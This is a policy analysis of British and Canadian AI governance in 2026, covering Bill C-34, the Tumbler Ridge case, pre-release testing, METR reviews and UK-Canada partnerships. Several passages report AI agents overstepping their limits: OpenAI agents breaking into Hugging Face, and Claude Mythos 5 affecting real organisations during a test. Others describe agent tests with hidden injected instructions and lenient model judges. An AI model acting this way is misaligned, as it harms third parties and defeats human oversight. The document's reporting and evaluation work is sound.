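Unlike the British act, the Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) names chatbots. It defines a chatbot service partly by whether people could use the service to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as friendship, romance or therapy. Because this part of the definition depends on capability, general assistants like ChatGPT would probably qualify alongside apps sold as companions. The duties would apply only to services whose user numbers reach a threshold the government has yet to set, and to smaller ones it designates as risky.

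An operator would have to reduce the risk that its chatbot communicates any of seven kinds of harmful content, including material that incites violence or leads a child to self-harm. It would also have to guard against the chatbot posing as a human or a licensed professional, manipulating users into an emotional attachment that cuts them off from other people, or encouraging suicide or violence. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt somebody, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available.

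Another clause of the bill responds to the killing of eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025, months before the killings, OpenAI's automated systems repeatedly flagged the killer's ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI banned the account but never contacted the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. Under the bill, a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, must issue guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police of such a risk. Guidelines are weaker than a duty to report, but companies would have to tell the Commission what criteria they use.

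The Commission could impose penalties of up to 3% of a company's global revenue or C$10 million, whichever is greater, and courts could impose larger fines for offences such as defying its orders (Fasken, *Government of Canada introduces the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). But the Commission does not exist yet. Geist (*Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026) quotes an opposition MP who said that, by the government's estimate, it would take 12 to 18 months or more to start making rules. Geist, a persistent critic of the bill, also objects that the bill leaves dozens of important questions to later regulations.

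Most of the argument in Ottawa has been about social media. The government intends to bar under-16s from holding accounts, though the Commission could exempt services that protect children well enough. Since the ban may start before the Commission is running, many Canadians could have to prove their age to services that later win an exemption. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, advised MPs to delay the ban until the Commission can assess the companies' safety plans. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that the bill was still in committee on 5 December and that amendments were due in the new year. The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass in some form. Its chatbot provisions are better than those in Britain's law, which is already in force.

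### A chatbot that encourages self-harm

If a companion app tells an unhappy 17-year-old that cutting herself would help, it is plainly harming a user. Nobody attacked her, and the company can still switch the app off.

In Britain, Ofcom's powers depend on the type of app. If the app is part of a social network, or searches the web for its answers, Ofcom can investigate whether the company protected a child from self-harm material and fine it if it didn't. If it is a standalone app that meets the three conditions, Ofcom has no power under the act as it stood in 2025, and ministers would first have to use their new power. The criminal law isn't much help either, because encouraging suicide is an offence in England and Wales only if the prosecution can prove that a person intended to encourage it, and a chatbot is not a person. The UK institute could study how often a model gives such answers,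 but it cannot order a company to change anything.

No regulator in Canada could act today, so a family's main recourse is to sue. Once in force, C-34 would clearly cover the case if the app is big enough or the government has designated it, because encouraging self-harm is on the bill's list of harmful behaviours. The crisis rule would probably apply too. The bill's definition of harmful *content* covers self-harm only where a child is at risk, but the rule on behaviour protects users of any age.

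### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose a company releases a model that is extremely good at finding weaknesses in software. A bank's engineers could use it to find and repair weaknesses in the bank's systems, while a thief could give it the same instructions to find a way in. The output may be identical in both cases, so a rule about harmful content can't distinguish between them.

Ofcom would have little to do here. The UK institute can test the model before release, if the company agrees, and warn ministers about what it can do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helps organisations defend themselves, and the police can prosecute the thief under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. None of these bodies can stop the company from releasing the model.

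Canada divides the work in much the same way among the Canadian institute, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the police. A cyber security bill, C-8, also passed its third reading in the Commons in March 2026 and went on to the Senate. The debate summary on openparliament.ca describes it as a cyber security framework that amends telecoms law. Such rules make possible victims harder to attack but do not regulate the model's developer. C-34 would apply to the model only in marginal cases, such as a chatbot teaching a terrorist how to disable a power station, because the bill's definition of terrorism content includes providing training or skills. Its list of harms would not cover helping an ordinary thief break into a bank's computers.

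The flaw-finding model also shows how one capability can raise problems in several categories. When the thief uses it, that is misuse. If the model broke into a network on its own initiative, as OpenAI's agents did, that would be an early sign of loss of control, and the laws against hacking would fit badly because they are written for human culprits. If the model's American owner then offered it only to American banks, the problem for Britain and Canada would be dependence. An official told to act on "shared concerns" could start with any of these problems.

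### Whether online safety crowds out the graver risks

People who worry most about advanced AI have reason to dislike the British wording. Online safety is popular and has visible victims, so a government can act on it and appear to be dealing with AI while leaving the most capable models alone. The parliamentary timetable gives this concern some support. On 8 September Nandy promised MPs a new law on children's devices. According to Hansard, the next item of business was artificial superintelligence, on which ministers have introduced no bill. In Canada the heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings on C-34, while nobody has revived the dead AI bill. Chatbot rules wouldn't fill the gap, because a company could obey every duty in C-34 and still release a model that writes cyberattacks or evades its developers' instructions.

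The counterargument is that governments should start where they have powers and where people are already being harmed. Ofcom can demand changes and fine companies that refuse. Nobody can do this to a developer over loss of control of AI. The public also wants action, and nine in ten parents who responded to the British consultation backed a social media ban for under-16s. A regulator with legal authority over chatbots could be useful beyond online safety, too. C-34 would require the largest chatbot companies to keep records and file safety plans with the Commission, whereas the two institutes rely on what companies choose to show them.

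This reply is partly right, but it overstates the powers. In September 2026 Britain's law did not cover many standalone chatbots, and Canada's was still a bill, which the Commons did not debate until October. Even where the British duties apply, the early results are discouraging. The chair of a House of Lords committee said in November that Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties to protect them began, according to the uncorrected transcript in the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026). However, nine months is a short time in which to judge the duties.

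There is little evidence that one subject has displaced the other. Different people work on each, and the UK institute was testing GPT-6 Astra in the same weeks that Nandy's officials were negotiating with Apple and Google. In December, Reynolds argued against a law on frontier AI. On his account, Britain's dependence on American models, the risk Carney talked about most, keeps it from legislating on misuse and loss of control. He did not blame a shortage of parliamentary time or the demands of child safety. Children's online safety is easier to legislate on partly because no minister expects a company to withdraw its best model in response.

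## How governments and AI companies can work together

Downing Street reported that Burnham and Carney wanted governments and the technology sector to work together on shared concerns, but it did not describe how. A company can cooperate in at least four ways: it can sign a voluntary code, let a public body test its models, sell to a government on agreed terms, or obey a law. The choice matters most when the company would rather not cooperate. A company that ignores a code or refuses a test faces some embarrassment, while one that breaks a contract may lose a customer, and one that breaks a law can face a fine or a court order.

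### What each country has

Canada has a voluntary code for companies that build or run advanced generative AI. Trudeau's government published it in September 2023 as a stopgap until Parliament passed the AI bill. Signatories promise, among other things, to assess a system's risks, bring in outside auditors before releasing it to the public, publish what it can and can't do, and keep a database of incidents reported after release. Cohere, BlackBerry and Telus were among the first to sign. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not, which left a large gap because Canada relies heavily on American models. No agency checks whether signatories keep their promises, and since the bill failed to pass, no law has been lined up to replace the code.

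Britain puts more weight on testing. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed that governments could test their models before release. But in 2024, Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that the UK institute could not get access to some developers' models, and that the Commons science committee wanted the next government to identify any company that had refused. Access has since improved, as the tests of GPT-6 Astra and the early look at Mythos show, but it still depends on the companies' consent. In 2025 the government also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that combine safety research with plans to use the companies' products in public services.

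The Canadian institute has no comparable public record of testing models before release. According to Lethbridge News Now (2026), the institute was still working with OpenAI at the end of April 2026 to get access to the company's safety protocols.

Purchasing gives officials more leverage than a code does, because a buyer can write terms into a contract and go to court over them. A department could insist, for instance, that a supplier report every security incident within a day. But the terms cover only what the government buys, and a company with hundreds of millions of other users may not care much about losing one ministry. Canada's best-known arrangements of this kind are with Cohere. The government committed up to C$240 million in December 2024 to support the company's access to computing power, and in August 2025 the two signed a memorandum of understanding on using its AI in the public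 service. Both suit Carney's aim of depending less on foreign suppliers. They do nothing to make American chatbots safer for the Canadians who use them. (Contracts can also restrict the buyer, which is how disputes over military use arise.)

Legal duties on frontier developers are the only approach that neither country has tried, although Britain's governing party once promised them. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), cites Labour's 2024 manifesto, which promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that summer, which set out the new government's programme, contained a similar commitment.

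### How a pre-release test runs

Details vary with the company and the model, and much of the work is confidential. Judging by the reports that developers and the UK institute have published since 2024, a test goes roughly like this:

1. The company tells the institute that a model is coming and offers access, usually to a near-final version that stays on the company's own computers. The company decides how early to do this, so the testers may have only days or weeks.
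2. The testers choose which dangers to look for, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. For some tests the company switches off the model's safeguards, because a model that refuses a request may still be capable of carrying it out.
3. They give the model sets of questions and practical tasks, repeating each one many times, since a model that fails on nine attempts may succeed on the tenth. Specialists also try to get round the safeguards.
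4. They compare the results with those of earlier models and, where possible, of human experts, then send their findings to the company. Ministers and security officials can see them too. The public usually gets a summary, either in the documents the company publishes at launch or from the institute.
5. The company decides whether to release the model as planned, add safeguards first, or wait.

*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, and the testers had deliberately left it connected to the internet, as was their standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and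 organisations. The institute published a report on the incident on 4 August and no longer enables internet access by default. In October, the institute and Anthropic published separate investigations together. The company evidently doesn't control everything the public learns from a test, and government testers can also make serious mistakes.

The institute cannot stop a release, whatever it finds, though ministers can ask a company to wait and perhaps embarrass one that refuses. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs from three parties on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The MPs added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the company and the institute disagree about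 safety.

Testing before release can also come too late. Rough explains that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI evaluation, so a government test timed for the public launch would not have prevented the break-in. A good test result also does not prove that a model is safe. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham about the pace of development, warning that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

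### The case for partnership

The argument for working with companies by agreement, and without a new law, seems to rest on three premises:

1. Companies hold the models and most of the knowledge about how they behave.
2. Governments hold legal powers and secret intelligence that companies lack.
3. Companies will share enough without compulsion.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts to find out how often its models had got into other people's systems without permission, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search, which no ministry could have carried out from outside the company.

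There is also good evidence for the second. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has said that rogue actors are interested in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. A company can see what its own users do, but it can't see attacks made with a rival's model, and it has no power to arrest attackers.

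These two premises show that each side needs the other, but they support a legal duty to share as strongly as they support a voluntary arrangement. Only the third is a reason to prefer a voluntary arrangement, so most of the dispute is about whether it is true.

### What the companies shared in 2026

Some of the best evidence of what AI companies will share voluntarily comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. The companies have given it unusually deep access, though no law in Britain or Canada required them to.

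In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might escape human control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from marked exceptions, no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

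This sharing exposed a case that Anthropic had missed. The company had first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had entered real systems during cyber tests. In August, while collecting material for METR, its staff noticed transcripts that the first search had overlooked, including one that showed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic disclosed it, and its later search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

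METR's autumn reviews are less reassuring. In August, Anthropic published a report that rated the risk of catastrophe from its models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the part about models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The terms of the October review allowed Anthropic to veto it or cut any part, but Anthropic did neither.

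METR had access to much more information in November, when it saw a private version of the same report and a large amount of other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

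Anthropic used that right heavily on a companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

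That reason may be sincere, since details of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to competitors and dangerous if the pace is already too high. But it is only a reason not to publish the evidence, and doesn't explain why a government that can keep secrets shouldn't see it. Drug companies must submit confidential data to medicines regulators, who aren't expected to publish it. Amodei had also promised in September that evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Cutting facts but not conclusions may technically keep that promise, but it means MPs and everyone else must take METR's word for the most important findings.

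Byrne raised the redactions with Burnham at the hearing on 30 November and asked whether the companies would accept more openness. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham answered that he had been speaking directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed.

American securities law requires companies that sell shares to tell investors about important risks, and this duty produced one disclosure. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said that it had not relied on observations of current models. No British or Canadian law required Anthropic to tell either government about this risk.

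### The cryptography statement

The strongest recent evidence that companies will share dangerous knowledge comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. In July, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which explains an attack its models found on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

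By December the companies were much more careful. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had told the US government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. This is a strong example for supporters of partnership, because two rival companies took a hazardous discovery to the government and kept it from criminals.

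The companies told the American government, but no public account has shown whether they also told Britain or Canada, whose banks and ministries depend on the same mathematics. Cooperation had limits even with Washington. *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, but the companies' statement announced no pause.

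Broken cryptography would hurt AI companies too, so they had a strong reason to report it. They have less reason to volunteer facts that might embarrass them or help a competitor. OpenAI kept quiet about its agents' takeover of the German wiki, and if the *Financial Times* was right, Anthropic held back its newest model from the UK institute in September. Self-interest doesn't explain everything, since Anthropic did disclose its own incidents. But the third premise looks weakest for the information a regulator would most want.

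### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, six of them children, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 without telling the police. Ottawa's dealings with the company show what a government can get from an AI company by asking.

*The Wall Street Journal* revealed the ban on 20 February. insauga's *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. shooting incident, minister says* (2026) reported that some of the posts had described scenarios of gun violence and that employees had considered alerting the authorities. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, called OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa. He and other ministers met them on 24 February and afterwards expressed "disappointment". CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026)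 reported that OpenAI had brought no "substantial new safety measures" but had promised to return with firmer proposals.

The proposals came two days later in a letter from Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy. O'Leary (2026) explained that human reviewers had looked at the flagged account and had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for going to the police. OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, because a user might be dangerous without stating a target, a method and a time. She wrote that under the new rules, the company would refer the same account to the police if it discovered the account today.

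She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public and then reported to the police. The company promised to get better at spotting banned users who return, to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, and to point people in distress to local help. It also said it would keep working on its referral criteria with the Canadian government and outside experts.

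On 30 April, Solomon told an audience in Ottawa that "hard cases make bad laws" and that the government had to see what OpenAI had provided before it could regulate, Lethbridge News Now reported. Six weeks later, his colleagues introduced the online safety bill, C-34.

In June 2025, no voluntary arrangement required OpenAI to call the police. Canada's code committed its signatories to monitor their systems and record incidents, but it set no rule on threats of violence, and OpenAI was not among the early signatories. OpenAI's staff used the company's own threshold to decide whether to call the police, and their decision was wrong by the standard the company later adopted. If OpenAI breaks the promises in O'Leary's letter, Ottawa can complain and call its executives to another meeting.

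A legal duty might have made a difference, depending on its wording. If Parliament had copied OpenAI's test of credible and imminent planning into law, the reviewers could have made the same decision without breaking the law. A lower threshold, such as reasonable grounds to suspect that a user might seriously hurt someone, would probably have covered the case, since employees were already considering a report. C-34 would not have settled the matter even if it had been in force, because its guidelines leave the decision to the company.

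A low threshold for reporting users to the police also has drawbacks. People write violent fiction, rant about their bosses and confess dark thoughts to chatbots, and a company that faces fines for missing a real threat will report many harmless users to be safe. Police might struggle to pick out the dangerous ones, and people who need help might stop talking to the chatbot. Canadian law already requires internet services to notify the police when they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has used the service for a child pornography offence, but illegal images are much easier to recognise than an intention to hurt someone.

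Either approach might still have missed the second account, because OpenAI had not noticed it and so could not report it. Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting eight months later.

A law would more clearly have helped after the killings, when ministers had to invite OpenAI in, wait for its proposals, and then wait again while the Canadian institute sought access to the company's safety protocols. A regulator with power to demand documents could have set a deadline. But OpenAI made new commitments within two days of the meeting, while C-34 had still not passed in December. Ottawa was sensible to accept a voluntary promise because nothing else was available quickly, though it would be less sensible to treat that promise as a substitute for the law.

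### Whether to make cooperation compulsory

Pressure to legislate was building in Britain before Carney arrived. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face break-in. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Ten days later Parliament's human rights committee called for an AI safety law and a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026).

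Byrne's committee opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain the safety concerns that had led them to leave, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) quotes Byrne saying that companies could not have "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control". In November the committee recommended targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It wanted to fill gaps in areas including access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and protection for whistleblowers.

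Two of the four principles Burnham gave MPs on 30 November were transparency, including rapid reporting of incidents, and independent verification, perhaps by experts based inside the companies. He presented the principles as the start of an international conversation and did not announce a law. A week later Reynolds argued against one, fearing that Britain would lose access to the best models.

His objection is much stronger against some duties than others. A company might delay a British launch if it first had to submit its model for testing, which the Call for Control, the statement that national leaders launched at the UN in September, would make mandatory. But a company would be unlikely to leave the country because it had to report a break-in by its own agents within, say, three days. Incident reporting takes little effort, and it reveals failures without exposing the model. The government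 also needs the information. After the summer's incidents it announced an "agentic AI incident response capability", which Rough mentions and which the trade press compared to first responders, but this capability will be of little use if companies don't have to report incidents.

Byrne's committee acknowledged that most frontier developers are outside British jurisdiction. But Ofcom already enforces the Online Safety Act against foreign companies with British users, and a law on AI could work the same way for products sold in Britain. Such a law would do little about a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories abroad.

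### The worry about capture

Close cooperation risks what economists call regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they oversee. This can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on the companies for information, hope to work for them later, or gradually come to see problems as the companies do. The House of Lords committee report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) warned of this risk, noted that rival developers were each seeking rules that suited them, and recommended stronger governance and transparency measures in the responsible department and in what is now the UK institute.

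Onwurah's letter of 4 September also concerned Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister and chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. He had accepted what she called a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep his ARIA post, which in her view created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic. ARIA doesn't regulate anyone, but the case shows how small the pool of senior people is. The memoranda of 2025 add to the problem by making the same companies both suppliers to the government and subjects of its tests.

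The usual reply is that keeping officials and developers apart would be worse, because officials wouldn't understand the models. The UK institute is good at its job partly because it recruits people who could work for the companies. Its recent conduct also doesn't suggest that the companies have captured it. It published the Mythos 5 incident, which embarrassed both Anthropic and itself, and it told the prime minister in November that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it.

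This is a fair defence of the institute's staff, but capture could also show up in what the government declines to do. When officials oppose a new regulator because companies might withdraw access, as *The Guardian* reported, the companies have influenced policy without having to ask. A legal right of access would reduce that influence, since the institute could publish harsh findings without fear of losing access to the next model. It would not end the problem, because a statutory regulator would hire from the same pool and the companies would lobby over its rules. Ministers could take a smaller step without legislation by publishing a list of the models that the institute asked to test but was not given, which is very close to what MPs asked for in 2024.

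## The AI security partnership between the UK and Canada

The UK institute regularly tests new models, while Canada's has published little about such testing, so Canada has a practical reason to work with the UK. The two governments announced cooperation on AI safety or security in May 2024, June 2025 and October 2026. Much of the October announcement repeats promises from 2024, though the governments now promise less on staff exchanges.

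### The agreements of 2024 and 2025

The Science of AI Safety Partnership dates from 20 May 2024, six months before Canada launched its institute. François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's industry minister at the time, and Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, set out its terms in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence*. They said that the two countries would:

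- share expertise on testing models, and put measures in place for professional exchanges and secondments (temporary postings of staff);
- share computing power, including some of the UK institute's priority access to the AI Research Resource, Britain's public supercomputers for AI;
- work with the American institute on "systemic AI safety", which means protecting the parts of society that come to rely on AI;
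- exchange information about safety standards and support international reports on AI risk.

Secondments come first among the three headline measures in the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), the short notice that announced the deal in Britain. But the ministers were announcing an intention, and they left the details to a memorandum of understanding that officials had yet to write.

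Carney and Starmer returned to the subject in Ottawa on 15 June 2025. The UK government's *Joint statement between the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom* (2025) sets out their Growth and Innovation Partnership, which ranges from semiconductors to nuclear fusion. They added national security as a purpose of their cooperation on AI, which the 2024 ministers had not mentioned. Each government would sign a memorandum with the company Cohere, and under the Canadian one Cohere would work with the Canadian institute. In the statement's defence and security section, the leaders agreed to explore research partnerships that would "address gaps in AI security".

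The main promise made for the institutes in 2025 was a partnership agreement between the two. No published text of that agreement has been found. The governments' October 2026 statement mentions a partnership agreement "first signed in 2024", but the published document from that year is a declaration of intent.

The follow-up is easiest to see in computing. In a written answer to an MP on 12 June 2026, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan cited a 2024 memorandum on computing and a December 2025 agreement between Britain's National Supercomputing Centre in Edinburgh and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada. The agreement will help provide large-scale computing for researchers. He said the two institutes were also collaborating but gave no example. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital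 infrastructure* (2025), also from December, has a similar line about the institutes.

### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

In April 2026 the UK institute tested Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said afterwards that many countries were "extremely interested in working with us". She said Britain would cooperate on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

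Australia got its agreement first, in May. In *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026), Britain's technology department, DSIT, justified the agreement partly by citing the UK institute's finding that advanced models were rapidly getting better at complex cyberattacks.

Britain and Canada then issued a warning on the same subject with Australia, New Zealand and the United States, their partners in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. The heads of six of the countries' cyber security agencies, two of them American, published *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) on 22 June. They expected frontier models to exceed what industry was preparing for, and said of this change, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

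The Five Eyes cyber security agencies reasoned that software users are exposed from the time somebody discovers a flaw until they install a repair. AI helps attackers find and use flaws faster, so a company that takes a month to install repairs is in much more danger than it used to be. The agencies told executives to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install updates sooner, replace unsupported software, limit who can log in to critical systems, and rehearse for a break-in. They admitted that none of this advice was new. It was all voluntary, and almost all of it was for the possible victims of attacks. The agencies addressed AI developers only as some of the "vendors" they asked to act.

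Two days later the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) said that defenders at Canadian organisations in some cases now had hours to respond, where they once had days or weeks. It added that it was taking part in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Mythos to find and repair software flaws. Canada therefore had its own connection to one frontier developer, through its cyber agency rather than its AI institute.

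### The October 2026 statement

The two governments announced a "renewed AI security partnership" on 13 October, while Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, was visiting London. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) has the same wording as the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), apart from a sentence about Solomon's visit. Neither gives a budget or timetable, but a shared text is firmer than the two separate Liverpool readouts.

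The partnership covers three areas, and the governments committed themselves more firmly to some measures than to others.

| Area | What the governments say they will do | What they will only prepare or explore |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards | Collaborate on interoperable standards | Identify priorities for later work on common international standards |
| Information-sharing | Improve the arrangements, including through Five Eyes channels, and share lessons on domestic resilience | None |
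| Technical cooperation | Establish regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, new risks and ways of testing | Staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations |

Interoperable standards are compatible enough for one country to recognise work done to the other's. For example, if Britain and Canada had compatible standards for protecting AI models from theft, a company that had passed an audit in Britain would not need another to sell to a Canadian ministry. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and neither country has an AI law that could include them, so they would probably matter first in government purchasing.

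The Five Eyes information-sharing channel is the most substantial addition to the 2024 partnership. If the UK institute found that a new model could break into a control system used in power stations, its full report would nearly amount to instructions for attackers, so officials could not send it to Ottawa by ordinary email. The Five Eyes countries already have secure systems and rules for handling one another's secrets. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which is part of Canada's signals intelligence agency, could receive such a report immediately. The Canadian institute is part of the industry department, so its staff would presumably need security clearances to read it.

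Two things could limit what Britain and Canada share through the channel. The UK institute gets much of its information from companies, which may have provided it on condition that the institute not pass it on, and an agreement between governments doesn't override that condition. The alliance also includes the United States, on which Carney wants Canada to depend less. Britain can send a report to Canada alone, but the two countries' secure arrangements for sharing reports are closely linked to those of the United States.

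**Technical cooperation.** The governments promised regular exchanges but did not say how often, so a quarterly video call would probably be enough. They agreed only to explore the more demanding items, including staff exchanges. On staff exchanges this is a step back from 2024, when ministers said they would put measures in place. Neither government has explained the change. Perhaps few secondments took place, or officials ran into trouble over clearances and pay. Australia's agreement with Britain includes staff exchanges outright, according to MLex's *UK, Australia announce AI security partnership* (2026), so the UK institute evidently doesn't object to them in principle.

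Telecompaper's *Canada, UK extend AI security partnership* omitted the word "exploring" and reported that the partnership would include staff exchanges and joint evaluations.

### A joint test of AI agents

The governments did not define "coordinated evaluations", but both institutes took part in a similar exercise in 2025, when an international network of government testing bodies jointly tested AI agents. Six other countries, including Singapore, Kenya and Japan, also took part, as did the European Commission. The network published the results when it met in Vancouver that July, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The fullest account is *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, so they withheld the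 names of the models.

Singapore led the half of the exercise on fraud and leaks of private information. It worked like this:

1. The participants put together 156 tasks, mostly from public collections, and translated them from English into eight other languages. Some tasks asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file that the agent had to open contained a hidden instruction to send somebody's money or data to a stranger. In a few the danger was carelessness: an agent told to post some tweets from a file had to notice that one of them contained a password.
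2. Singapore gave the tasks to two models, along with simulated tools, so that no real money or data could move.
3. Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely.
4. People who knew the language judged the same runs, and the participants compared their verdicts with those of the models.

The larger agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. In an earlier exercise where models only answered questions, the best scores reached about 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model that gives safe answers may still act unsafely when carrying out tasks.

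The larger agent failed half of its runs, but not always by doing harm. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or could not work the tools, and in English about 30% of the innocent tasks went wrong in execution. The pass rate therefore depends on both caution and competence, so a more capable model could score better without being any more cautious. Each agent tried each task only once per language, and a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks.

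The model judges were unreliable. One disagreed with the human verdict in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. They were usually too lenient, and classed a request for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. This matters for a small institute because using models as judges is the obvious way to save on staff.

The UK institute led the other half, on cyberattacks, and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. The tests used two open models, Model E and Model F, and two public sets of "capture the flag" problems, in which the agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Cybench has 40 professional-level problems, and Intercode has 79 easier ones. The agents made ten attempts at each problem. The testers then changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the score.

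Most of the changes made little difference. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process on a problem, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. Model E reached the lower limit in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, but it used the extra tokens unproductively. Model F tended to stop early.

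The choice of problems had the largest effect on the results, with both models doing far worse on Cybench. Chance also had a large effect. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode problems on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same with 39. An institute that tried each problem once could easily have reported a different result the next day. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so paying for more attempts would have reduced it little.

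The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary for general readers, advises testers to try out settings on a few problems first, allow the agent enough tokens that more would not help, and check that every problem can be solved. The agents had run into faults in the practice systems, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the problems they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

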